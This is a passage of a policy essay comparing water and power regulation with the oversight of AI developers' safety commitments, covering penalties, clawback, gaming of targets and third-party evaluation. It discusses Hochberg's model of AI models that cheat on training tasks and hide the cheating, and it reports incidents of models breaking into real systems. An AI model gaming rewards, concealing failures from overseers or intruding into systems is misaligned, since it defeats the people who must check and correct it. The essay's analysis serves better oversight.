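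Ofwat chose the ratio because companies had finished about 76% of their environmental schemes on time in the previous period, or about three for every one that was late. Companies with a specific commitment covering those schemes finished about 90% on time, although they may already have been better organised.

Anglian Water and Southern objected that planning permission and supply problems could delay work through no fault of their own. Ofwat replied that it counts each programme as a whole, so an early project can make up for a late one, and that it allows a year's grace where a programme contains few projects. It also told the CMA about Severn Trent, whose original plan left much of the work until late in the period. Ofwat challenged that schedule, and in March 2025 Severn Trent told investors it expected to earn up to £50 million for finishing work on time. The CMA kept the formula.

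The penalty is fairly small because it is close to what a company gains by waiting. A company that collects £1 million now and spends it a year later saves roughly a year's cost of capital, and the penalty takes that saving away. The penalty is not based on the harm that another year of sewage does to a river. In the example, finishing a tank on time instead of a year late is worth £56,000 to the company, counting the penalty it avoids and the reward it earns. If hurrying would cost £100,000, the company is better off finishing late, unless an environmental regulator also takes action.

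In August 2026 Ofwat proposed a simpler version for some newly funded schemes, with no reward and a penalty that starts only after twelve months' grace (*PR24 cost change process*, 2026). Ofwat dropped the reward because it cannot easily tell whether a date is demanding or is just the one the company already expected to meet. That objection is even stronger for AI safeguards. A developer that negotiated a generous deadline could collect a bonus for doing nothing difficult, so a regulator should pay for punctuality only when it has independent evidence that the deadline is hard to meet.

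### When customers get their money back

Water customers pay for many projects before they are built. If a company never builds one, Ofwat claws the money back for customers. This condition applies to 80% of the funding for improvements. Projects that are half built when the period ends in March 2030 are harder to deal with.

Ofwat originally said it would not take the money back from companies that were slightly late, but would "reserve the right" to do so if they were significantly late. Southern worried that it could spend most of the money for a project, miss the date and have to return all of it. The CMA agreed that this uncertainty could harm customers. A company might avoid starting a worthwhile project that it could not be sure of finishing by 2030, and the rule would then cause some of the delay it was meant to prevent.

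One remedy would have been to let investors earn a higher return as compensation for the risk. The consultancy KPMG, working for three of the companies, estimated that clawback of unfinished projects would cost a typical company 0.25% of its regulated equity. The CMA rejected this remedy because the risk came from unclear rules, and customers should not have to pay investors for a risk that Ofwat could remove by writing clearer ones. Ofwat published guidance in November 2025 and reissued it in February 2026. For a project with £10 million of funding, it works like this:

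| Position in March 2030 | What happens to the £10 million | Late-delivery penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished, at least £6 million spent, company will finish it | The company keeps it, but must return it if the project is still unfinished in 2035 | Yes |
| Unfinished, less than £6 million spent, company will finish it | The company returns it, then receives the same funding for 2030–35, adjusted for changes in prices | Yes |
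| Company does not plan to finish it | The company returns it | Not applicable |
| No longer needed, and stopping benefits customers | The company keeps £600,000 for development costs and returns the rest | Not applicable |

Ofwat first proposed a threshold of 70% of the funding, as The Water Report described, before settling on 60%. The threshold does not apply to routine work such as replacing water mains and installing meters, where Ofwat takes back the money for whatever the company has not done. A company can start and finish this work quickly, so it has less excuse for leaving it unfinished.

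The 6% allowance for cancelled work prevents waste, because a company that had to return all the funding might build something useless just to keep it. Southern wanted to keep whatever it had reasonably spent on a cancelled project, but Ofwat expects a company to decide whether to go ahead before construction starts, when it should have paid only for studies and design. The CMA thought 6% was a reasonable amount for that.

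CCW, the watchdog for water customers, wanted a stricter system. Its *Our response to Ofwat’s PR24 consultation on changes to Price Control Deliverables* asked for automatic clawback of funding for all undelivered work and for penalties that always leave a company worse off for delaying. Advisers to a group of Thames Water's investors wanted to abolish clawback, partly because they thought it could make companies put off investment. Ofwat defended its position by pointing out that the Independent Water Commission had supported keeping clawback. Ofwat's guidance is a sensible compromise, although a company can pass the 60% test by spending money without making much progress.

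Ofwat's proposals of August 2026 would also guard against exaggerated requests. If a company obtains extra money to repair ageing equipment and then underspends its ordinary budget, Ofwat would take back the underspend, up to the amount of the extra funding. A company that received £20 million more and then left £15 million of its ordinary budget unspent would return £15 million. An AI regulator could attach a similar condition to deadline extensions. If a developer got more time because it said it lacked the engineers to finish a safeguard, and then moved engineers from that work to a new product, it would lose the extension.

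### Wildfires and PG&E

British water companies face mostly small, frequent penalties. California's electricity companies also risk rare, enormous ones, because their power lines can start wildfires. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric supply most of the state.

In 2007 the San Diego company's equipment started a fire that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,500 homes. The next year, campaigners asked the state's utility regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, for new rules. They wanted companies to report every fire their equipment started, map the most dangerous areas and prepare for extreme winds. PG&E and Edison resisted, and the Commission did not require the reports until 2014 or the maps until 2018. In 2012 it ordered Edison and the San Diego company to write fire prevention plans but let PG&E decide whether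 it needed one. PG&E decided it did not, and submitted a six-page summary.

The Commission was poorly equipped to argue because it had no wildfire prevention specialist on its staff from 2008 to 2018. The companies also had a financial reason to neglect maintenance. They earned a profit on approved capital investment but not on maintenance spending, and they could keep whatever they did not spend from the maintenance budget.

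In 2017 PG&E's equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires in Northern California, including fires that killed 44 people. The legislature responded by requiring every power company to have a wildfire plan, but the first plans were not due until 2019. In November 2018 an old and badly inspected PG&E line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in and around the town of Paradise.

California holds electricity companies strictly liable for such fires. A company must compensate the owners of damaged property even if it did nothing wrong, much as a government must pay for property it takes for public use. PG&E faced claims of up to $30 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, and the court fined it $3.5 million. The Commission's largest penalty against it was $1.9 billion, about 6% of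 the possible claims.

Specialists who have worked on California's wildfire rules generally believe that liability influenced the companies much more than fines did, which is plausible given the sums involved. But all three companies faced the same liability and behaved very differently. San Diego Gas & Electric greatly improved its precautions after its own fire in 2007, while PG&E kept underspending for another decade. Managers can easily ignore a huge penalty for a rare event they have never experienced.

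In 2019 the legislature created a fund to help pay claims above $1 billion, so that a bad fire would be less likely to bankrupt a company. A company with a valid safety certificate gets better terms from the fund. The Commission presumes that the company acted reasonably, and even if it did not, the law usually limits how much it must repay. To get a certificate, a company needs an approved wildfire plan, an assessment of its safety culture, safety reporting to its board, and executive pay tied to safety. Michael Wara of Stanford Law School, who has advised the state on wildfire risk, thinks the pay rule would work better if executives had to wait ten years or more for some of the money, so that a disaster in year eight would cost the people whose decisions led to it.

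In 2020 the state approved the companies' plans despite finding "serious deficiencies" in every one. Its wildfire safety office argued that a higher standard would have meant rejecting plans for years, and that without approved plans nobody could have held the companies to any promises. The argument is reasonable for the first year or two of a new system, but it depends on someone later checking whether the companies kept their promises. The office did not report until February 2023 that PG&E had not substantially complied with its 2020 plan.

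The California State Auditor found in 2022 that a company's record of carrying out its plan did not affect whether it received its next certificate. The Commission's inspectors had also found thousands of violations, and the Commission penalized none of them, though it did fine companies for similar violations after accidents. In terms of the deterrence condition, the Commission had improved detection but left the penalty at zero for violations found by inspection.

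Specialists agree that the new system has considerably reduced the risk of fires, but some risk remains. In January 2025 the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Southern California Edison, which held a valid safety certificate at the time, later told investors that its equipment would probably be found to have been involved. The claims threatened to exhaust the state fund. In September 2025 the legislature agreed to add $18 billion, half from the companies' shareholders and half from their customers, and ordered a report by April 2026 on how to share the cost of future disasters. Strict liability remained in force in 2026, but customers stood to pay much of the cost, which weakens the incentive that made liability effective.

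### Fines compared with a month's revenue

A fine for releasing an AI model without a promised safeguard has to exceed what the developer would lose by waiting. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Suppose a developer earns $24 billion a year and expects a new model to raise that by 10%. Each month of delay would then lose it $200 million in revenue.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals less than four hours of the new model's revenue. New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation, which will apply from January, is $3 million, or about eleven hours of that revenue. Even the smallest company subject to California's main rules earns $1 million in less than a day.

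The EU's maximum fine is far larger. At 3% of worldwide turnover, it would be $720 million, or about three and a half months of the new model's revenue. If the developer were certain to be caught, this would deter it from skipping a safeguard that took three months to build. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the expected fine would be $180 million, less than one month of the model's revenue.

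No fine now in force is large enough to make a developer accept a longer delay. Waiting a year would cost the developer $2.4 billion in revenue. With a one in four chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $9.6 billion, or 40% of the company's annual revenue, for waiting to be the less expensive choice. Karnofsky thought some of the safeguards Anthropic had once promised might take years.

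These sums partly overstate the gain from a breach, because they count revenue rather than profit and some customers will buy the model later anyway. But a company that falls behind may lose customers for good, which would make the gain from a breach larger. The sums also leave out the harm to a company's reputation and the EU's power to restrict a model, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

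### What could work better than a single fine

A daily charge would be more effective than one fixed fine, because the penalty would grow with the developer's gain from releasing early. The model in the example brings in about $6.7 million a day. If the regulator has an even chance of discovering that a safeguard is missing, a charge of more than $13.4 million for every day the model was on sale would remove the developer's reason to release it early. To set the charge, the regulator would need the developer's sales figures, but not a forecast of how long the safeguard would take to build, which is harder to check.

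The charge should apply only while the unprotected model is in use. A water company has already collected its customers' money, so it owes them compensation for each month of delay. But a developer that keeps its model off the market until the safeguard is ready is doing what an if-then commitment requires, and a penalty for slowness would push it to declare the safeguard finished too soon. An AI regulator also usually has no advance payment to claw back, so the nearest equivalent is to make the developer surrender what it earned from the model while the safeguard was missing.

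One advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know which safeguards are feasible. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to find out for itself. But injured people must prove where the harm came from. Investigators can often trace a wildfire to a particular power line, whereas victims of an AI-assisted attack would have to show which model helped the attacker and that the help made a difference. Strict liability would spare them from proving carelessness, but they would still have to prove that connection. PG&E's bankruptcy also shows that even a very large company can run out of money after a disaster much smaller than the worst ones AI developers say they are guarding against.

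Insurance can cover damages greater than a company's assets, and the company pays for a remote risk through a yearly premium. If an insurer covers $50 billion of damage and puts the chance of a claim at 1% a year, the premium must be at least $500 million. A safeguard that halves the risk would then save the developer $250 million a year, whether or not a disaster ever happens. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the safeguards and refuse cover if they were poor.

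Insurance also weakens caution, because the insured company no longer bears the whole loss. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers can still reduce harm overall if the market is structured well. Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. The rule would bar a developer from relying on an insurer it alone owned. Trout does not expect such a market to form unless governments require it.

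Critics of the idea point to insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or that taught clients to tick boxes and hide information. For AI, the greatest difficulty is estimating the 1% used in the example, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. If the true figure were 3%, the premium would be a third of what it should be. California's wildfire fund has a similar weakness, because its better terms depend on a certificate that the state has been very reluctant to refuse.

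A regulator can avoid most of these calculations by refusing permission to deploy a model. The developer earns nothing from the model until it satisfies the regulator, so delay costs it revenue from the start. The regulator does not have to estimate the gain or the chance of catching a breach. This threat is also more credible than California's threat to withhold a safety certificate, because customers can usually keep using the old model.

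A licensing system that began at the point of sale would not have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the models were still in an internal test. The regulator would also need rules for training and internal use, inspectors who could detect violations, and a fine for each day that a developer broke the rules.

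## How firms meet a target without meeting its purpose

A penalty works only if the regulator knows that the firm has missed its target. A firm that cannot meet a target can say so and ask for relief, or it can avoid having to ask by making its results look as if it has met the target.

Firms can game a target when it doesn't fully measure what it is meant to achieve. Suppose a regulator wants filters that stop dangerous requests, and will fine any developer whose filter stops fewer than 95% of 1,000 test attacks. One developer's filter stops 90%. The developer could spend $10 million strengthening the filter against attacks in general, or $1 million training it on attacks that closely resemble the test. Either would raise the score to 97%, so the developer has a reason to choose the cheaper option, which would leave the public with a filter that is hardly better against new attacks. This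 can happen without anyone lying, as managers reward the engineers who raise the score and work that doesn't affect the score gradually loses staff.

Gaming takes four main forms.

| Form | Water example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | Recording a pass for a sample that failed | Reporting results from a test nobody ran |
| Choosing what is sampled | Taking samples only on good days | Publishing the best of twenty test runs |
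| Shifting effort from unmeasured work | Maintaining only the equipment that inspectors check | Training a filter on attacks that resemble the test |
| Redefining the measure | Reclassifying serious spills as minor ones | Raising a capability threshold as a model approaches it |

Falsifying data is always dishonest, but the other forms can have innocent explanations. A firm may have a poor sampling method or a good reason to change a definition. Outsiders therefore need evidence of both intent and results. Two utility cases are unusually well documented on both.

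### Southern Water's sewage samples

Southern Water cleans sewage at 365 treatment works in the south of England. Environment Agency permits set numerical limits for about 300 of them, including limits on the quality of the water released. The agency used to take the samples to check whether works met their limits, but companies took over most of this sampling in 2009.

Sometimes no water was flowing out of a works when the sampler arrived. The company then had to sample on another day under one of the two sampling programmes, but under the other the missing sample counted as a pass.

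Staff exploited this rule between 2010 and 2017, according to Ofwat's penalty decision (2019). Southern should have kept the sampling dates from the people who ran the works, but lists of upcoming samples circulated among them. Before a sample was due, they sent wastewater to another works by tanker, or pumped it around inside the works, so that none flowed out. Some employees felt that senior managers were pressuring them to do this.

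Southern had a financial reason to hide failures. From 2015, it could lose up to £16.8 million a year on each of two targets for its treatment works. For 2015–16 it reported that only two of 293 works had failed, and called this the best performance in its history. The corrected figure was six. Southern had also reported that failing works served none of the population that the measure covered. The corrected figure was about 2.6%, which alone should have led to a £16.8 million penalty. Over the whole period, Southern avoided about £75 million in penalties.

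Regulators' inquiries indirectly exposed the manipulation. In December 2016 the Environment Agency told Ofwat that it was investigating Southern's compliance data. In June 2017 Ofwat used its legal powers to demand board papers and other records. While collecting archived emails for Ofwat, Southern noticed irregularities in the sampling, and in November 2017 it began an internal investigation. It told Ofwat in March 2018. The investigators searched about 3 million emails and attachments. Southern later reviewed 584 occasions when a works had reported no flow, and judged 99 very likely to be artificial and another 71 probably artificial.

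The missing samples concealed faults at the works. Engineers who reviewed ten of them for Ofwat found equipment that was too small or kept failing, and repairs that came late even after repeated breaches. Some works probably could not have met their permits reliably without investment that Southern had failed to make. The company could have told its regulators this while there was still time to act, though the admission would have done it some harm.

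Ofwat set the penalty at £37.7 million, or 6.7% of the turnover of Southern's wastewater business, against a legal maximum of 10%. It then reduced the fine to £3 million in return for undertakings, which included £31.7 million in rebates to customers. Southern also had to return £91.2 million to customers for the penalties it had avoided and the delay in paying them. It agreed not to pay staff bonuses for personal wastewater objectives in any year when the company missed its wastewater targets.

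Ofwat confirmed in February 2026 that Southern had completed its commitments. IEMA's *Southern Water punished over 'shocking' wastewater spills* reports that the company was also fined £20.3 million in 2007 for an earlier offence, which had let it raise its prices too far.

### Southern California Edison's surveys and injury records

From 1997 to 2003, Southern California Edison could earn extra money for keeping customers satisfied and staff injuries low. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) describes the scheme. At first, the benchmark for customer satisfaction was that 64% of those surveyed would give one of the top two scores, "5" or "5+". Results within three percentage points of the benchmark brought no reward or penalty. Beyond this margin, each point brought a reward or penalty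 of $2 million, up to $10 million a year.

Maritz Research, an independent company, surveyed customers by telephone, but Edison supplied the phone numbers. The planners who designed customers' electrical connections knew which entries Maritz would reject. If they expected a customer to complain, some left the number blank, scrambled the digits or typed letters instead. Others entered their own number, a relative's, or one from a list of customers they could rely on to give a 5+. It was easier for meter readers to influence who rated them, because Maritz surveyed only those customers for whom the meter reader had pressed a particular button.

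Planners also pressed customers for high scores, which staff called "selling the survey". They gave customers flashlights and golf balls with slogans about 5+ service, and some told customers that a 4 counted as zero. Managers approved the gifts and the requests for high scores. The Commission also heard that managers told planners to do whatever it took to get a good response.

An anonymous letter to a senior vice president in March 2003 alleged that planners were manipulating the survey and that management knew. Edison's internal auditors investigated and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second anonymous letter in November made more serious allegations, and Edison hired outside lawyers. Edison took the matter to the Commission in March 2004. It then examined its safety records and found that it had undercounted first aid incidents, which had helped it earn rewards for a low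 injury rate.

Edison's lawyers found at least 36 people who had engaged in deliberate misconduct. The Commission's staff then found "a wider scale of misconduct", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wider Scale of Faked Data Seen at Edison*. Edison maintained that the effect was trivial. By its count, employees had substituted their own numbers in only nine completed surveys, and most of the numbers Maritz rejected had innocent explanations. The Commission rejected this account because so many employees had described the practice, at some risk to themselves. Nobody could reconstruct the true scores, but the Commission decided the data were too unreliable to justify any reward.

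| Consequence for Edison | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refund of customer satisfaction rewards | $28 million |
| Refund of safety rewards | $20 million |
| Further rewards Edison had to give up | $35 million |
| Refund of part of a staff bonus scheme that customers had funded | $32.7 million |
| Fine | $30 million |

The judge in the case had proposed a $40 million fine. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison is hit hard for fraud on survey* reports that the judge thought the facts warranted $102 million but gave Edison credit for excellent cooperation once the fraud was known. Edison also had trouble with accurate reporting in a later case about subsidized light bulbs. The Commission ordered it to credit customers with $76.1 million for bulbs that could not be accounted for, return $6.8 million in incentives and pay a $19.06 million fine.

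### What the public record shows about AI developers

No regulator seems to have found that a leading AI developer falsified its safety results. There is better evidence that developers choose which results to publish. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) notes that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing it. If 27 models were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would typically be about two standard deviations above the average. Testing many variants is plainly deliberate, but the ranking measures how much people like a model's answers, so this example doesn't show that Meta or anyone else has selected safety results in the same way.

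A developer can also examine too little of its own evidence by mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, and that the company discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Like Southern Water, Anthropic found something in its own files because an outsider had asked to see them, though nothing suggests that Anthropic had hidden it.

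The clearest example of a mistaken self-assessment is in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that it had not noticed and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During those months, Anthropic could have stated in good faith that its protections were working. To its credit, it published the error. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers other unflattering disclosures, including unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

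It is harder to tell whether developers are shifting effort towards whatever gets measured. They publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Developers might not know either.

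Redefinition is the easiest form to see because developers publish new versions of their frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has given reasons for these changes, but a company whose models are approaching a threshold benefits from moving it. The disputed allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex raised a similar difficulty, since OpenAI was defending its reading of its own framework.

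### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models, with varying levels of access. In May 2026, it examined the company's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim (METR, 2026).

In October, METR turned to reviewing Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions.

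The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is some evidence that the redactions made Anthropic look better than it should have, although it doesn't show that this was their purpose. Someone who read only the public report couldn't have corrected for it.

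METR had much better access for its next assessment, under terms Anthropic had announced in October. Anthropic shared extensive internal data, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

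The public still could not check most of the reasoning. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious reason, since the evidence concerned how to do AI research faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

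Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that relying on good relations with the companies affected how METR worked and how far it contested redactions. Ofwat, by contrast, did not need Southern Water's goodwill to obtain the company's board papers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

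On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three reject OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

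Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI's rules allowed. An AI developer can reasonably keep some secrets, even from an evaluator. OpenAI had also cooperated when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. But employees who think they could lose their jobs over how they speak to an evaluator will probably tell it less, and the evaluator will learn mostly what management has decided to share. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

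A written agreement could prevent much of this uncertainty by specifying what employees may tell the evaluator without asking first and requiring the evaluator to keep trade secrets confidential. The company could then discipline someone for going beyond it, and a court or regulator could check whether they had.

### Audits, protected staff and several measures

Edison's survey company was independent, but its results were unreliable because Edison controlled the list of customers. An outside evaluator has the same weakness if it tests only the models a developer chooses or reads only the developer's report, so it must also be free to choose its own evidence.

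Outside checks on water companies' figures are still uneven. Thames Water's *Our reporting criteria and compliance with common guidance* (2026) shows that outside auditors check its leakage figures to an international standard. The company relies on an internal sign-off for compliance with discharge permits, the kind of measure that Southern manipulated, because the Environment Agency assesses the score. This arrangement would not have caught Southern, because its artificial passes looked like ordinary days without flow.

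Random checks could have caught it. Of Southern's 584 no-flow events, 170 were probably or very likely artificial, or 29%. If an inspector had picked ten events at random, the chance of including at least one of the 170 would have been

1 − 0.71^10 ≈ 97%

The inspector would still have had to recognize the deception, and Southern needed a long study of tanker records, flow data and emails to do that. But having to explain ten dry outfalls in detail would have been much riskier than only having to record them. Unannounced sampling would also have made the deception harder, because it depended on knowing the sampling dates.

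AI developers are harder to audit because, as Cotra argues, they do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. An auditor can't confirm that "risk is low" the way an accountant can confirm a bank balance. Regulators could start with narrower claims, such as which filters were running on which products and dates. A random check of that kind might have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap much sooner.

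Staff often know that a firm is gaming a target before any auditor does. Edison's case began with anonymous letters, and its internal auditors dismissed the main allegation in the first one. In a study of Edison's employees, 62% said fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting unethical behavior. Employees therefore need a protected way to report directly to the regulator, and the protection has to cover honest mistakes. California's SB 53 protects AI company employees who report violations, but it can help only if they know the company's safety framework well enough to recognize a violation.

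Using several measures makes some kinds of gaming harder, especially when the measures come from different sources. Southern's samples did not match its tanker records, for example, and an AI regulator could compare a developer's test scores with attacks reported by users. Keeping at least one test secret and attaching no money to it also helps, because nobody then has a reason to train for it. If scores on the official test rise and scores on the secret one do not, the regulator should suspect gaming. Adding requirements to a checklist, however, can create a new way to cheat.

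### A checklist that two failing models can pass

Suppose a rule requires an AI service to block more than 80% of attacks seeking biological weapons advice and more than 80% of those seeking help with hacking. A provider has two models, and neither meets both requirements.

| Service | Biology attacks blocked | Hacking attacks blocked | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | No |
| Model B | 70% | 95% | No |
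| A or B, chosen at random for each request | 82.5% | 82.5% | Yes |

The provider has improved neither model, but the combined service passes. An attacker who can repeat a biology request will soon reach Model B.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, proved exactly when a regulator can rule this out. In their model, the regulator sees only how a service behaves on test cases. The provider pays a fee, C, to enter the market and chooses from a set of licences. Each licence lets it earn an amount that depends on the test evidence. The regulator wants two things:

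- A provider that breaks the rule expects to earn no more than C under any licence.
- A provider that complies expects to earn more than C under at least one licence.

Both are possible if and only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convex means that any random mixture of failing results also fails. Closed means, roughly, that a result exactly on the boundary between passing and failing counts as a failure.

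The convexity condition is needed because, under any licence, the random service in the example expects to earn the average of what Models A and B would earn. If neither model could recover the fee alone, the random service can't either, even though it passes the checklist. If a licence makes the random service profitable, it also makes at least one of the failing models profitable. The regulator therefore has to admit a provider that fails the checklist or exclude one that passes.

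A checklist usually violates the condition, because a provider fails if it falls short on any item, but mixing services that fail on different items can produce a pass. Singh and colleagues point out that a regulator can close the loophole by also failing every mixture of failing results. In the example, a service that blocks all of one kind of attack and 80% of the other fails, but an equal mix of two such services with opposite strengths blocks 90% of each. The stricter rule would therefore have to require the two percentages to average more than 90%. That would exclude an honest provider whose single model blocks 85% of each, even though it meets the original checklist.

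The theorem assumes that the regulator cannot look inside the service. An evaluator with inside access could test Models A and B separately and require each to pass, which would remove the loophole without raising the standard for everyone else. This is a good argument for giving evaluators that access. The theorem also assumes that providers know how their models will perform and care only about expected profit, so it shows which rules can be gamed but not how many providers would game them.

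### Do harsher penalties encourage concealment?

An obvious remedy for gaming is a heavy penalty, but critics object that firms will respond by hiding their failures better. Hochberg offers a mathematical version of this objection. It concerns AI models that cheat during training, but a firm facing an impossible target has similar choices. On a task that cannot be done honestly, the model can cheat openly, conceal its cheating or admit that it cannot do the task. If the developer withholds the reward from any cheating it detects, the payoffs are:

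open cheating = 1 − d_O − k

concealed cheating = 1 − d_K − k − c

The reward is 1. Suppose the cost of cheating is k = 0.05 and the extra cost of concealing it is c = 0.10. Suppose also that the chance of detection is d_O = 80% for open cheating and d_K = 20% for concealed cheating.

| Developer's response | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Admitting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 |
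| Withhold the reward if caught | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Also impose a fine equal to the reward | −0.65 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Also impose a fine of four times the reward | −3.05 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Withhold the reward if caught, and pay 0.70 for admitting failure | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The moderate penalties replace open cheating with concealed cheating, which is worse for the developer because it no longer sees the problem. A very large penalty works in this example, but only because the developer catches a fifth of concealed cheating and never punishes an honest model by mistake. Rewarding honesty achieves the same result without the large penalty.

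For firms, the objection applies mainly to penalties for missing a target. Suppose a firm has already missed one. It can admit this and pay a penalty M, or lie and run a probability p of being caught, in which case it pays M plus an extra penalty F for misreporting. If lying costs nothing else, honesty is cheaper when

F > M × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose missing a target costs a firm M, and a firm caught lying about the miss pays a further penalty, F. If M is £10 million and the firm has a one in four chance of being caught, F must exceed £30 million to deter lying. If M doubles to £20 million, F must exceed £60 million. A regulator that raises the cost of missing a target without raising the penalty for lying therefore encourages concealment. Raising that penalty discourages concealment by a firm that has not yet lied.

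By this test, Ofwat's penalty for Southern was too low. Southern avoided about £75 million, and the extra penalty was £37.7 million, including the rebates that partly replaced the fine. Misreporting would have been profitable unless Southern expected at least a two in three chance of being caught. This calculation leaves out the damage to Southern's reputation and any criminal penalties, which the Environment Agency was pursuing separately.

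A serious drawback of a large F is that it gives a firm that has already lied more reason to keep lying. To counter this, regulators can reduce the penalty for firms that come forward, as the judge proposed for Edison. The discount should be largest for a firm that confesses before anyone has complained, so Edison, which had received two letters before it went to the Commission, would get a smaller one.

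Rewarding honest admissions can also tempt a firm to call a target impossible when it is only expensive. In Hochberg's model, the developer checks some of the reports that a task cannot be done and pays nothing for the false ones. A regulator that treats honest infeasibility claims leniently would likewise need a way to check whether such claims are true.

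## Testing a claim that a commitment is infeasible

Appeal bodies and courts have for decades judged firms' claims that they cannot meet a target. They seldom find proof that something is impossible, so they mostly compare the firm with others, examine what it has tried and ask what more time would change. The British water appeals that ended in March 2026 are a useful case because the published decisions set out each side's evidence for each target.

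### What the water companies asked for

Anglian, Northumbrian, South East, Southern and Wessex rejected Ofwat's price controls for 2025 to 2030. They said Ofwat had allowed too little money to maintain their pipes and treatment works, set investors' returns too low, and set some performance targets they were bound to miss. According to the CMA's *Final Determinations* (2026), they wanted £2.7 billion in revenue beyond the £26.6 billion Ofwat had allowed. The CMA granted £463 million, or 17% of the request. Its provisional decision in October 2025 would have allowed 21%, according to Business Stream's *Your guide to the final PR24 determinations*.

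| Company | Extra revenue sought (£ million) | Change granted (£ million) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglian | 918 | 150 | 16% |
| Northumbrian | 290 | −9 | None |
| South East | 282 | 62 | 22% |
| Southern | 949 | 155 | 16% |
| Wessex | 243 | 106 | 44% |

More than half of this money had little to do with whether the companies could deliver. It came from a higher allowed return for investors, mainly because interest rates had risen since Ofwat's decision. The CMA cut the companies' combined allowance for routine costs by £32 million and added £289 million for improvement projects. When it agreed that a project was necessary but doubted the price, it cut the request by 10% to 30%.

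The CMA decided that the costs of six projects were still too uncertain, so it let the companies apply for money once they have better estimates. This removed £147 million from Northumbrian's immediate allowance, for a scheme to connect water supplies in Suffolk. The removal helps explain why Northumbrian's revenue went down. The CMA had warned that an appeal is not a "one-way bet", because the CMA can reopen any part of a price control. That risk gives a company some reason not to bring a weak case.

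The companies also made 41 requests about performance targets, penalties and related rules. The CMA accepted two in full and six in part, according to its *Final Determinations Volume 3* (2026). Three disputes over targets show what kind of evidence persuaded it.

### A target that most companies had missed

Anglian and Southern disputed Ofwat's five-minute target for supply interruptions, which applied in every year of the period. Southern pointed out that only four of 17 companies had met the similar target for 2023–24. Anglian calculated that the median company had averaged 9 minutes 38 seconds over four years, and that even a company at the upper quartile had averaged 6 minutes 18 seconds.

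Ofwat replied that Anglian itself had achieved 5 minutes 2 seconds in 2020–21, down from 18 minutes 39 seconds the year before. Ten companies also expected to reach five minutes in the first year of the new period. Ofwat thought the recent averages showed only that many companies were performing badly.

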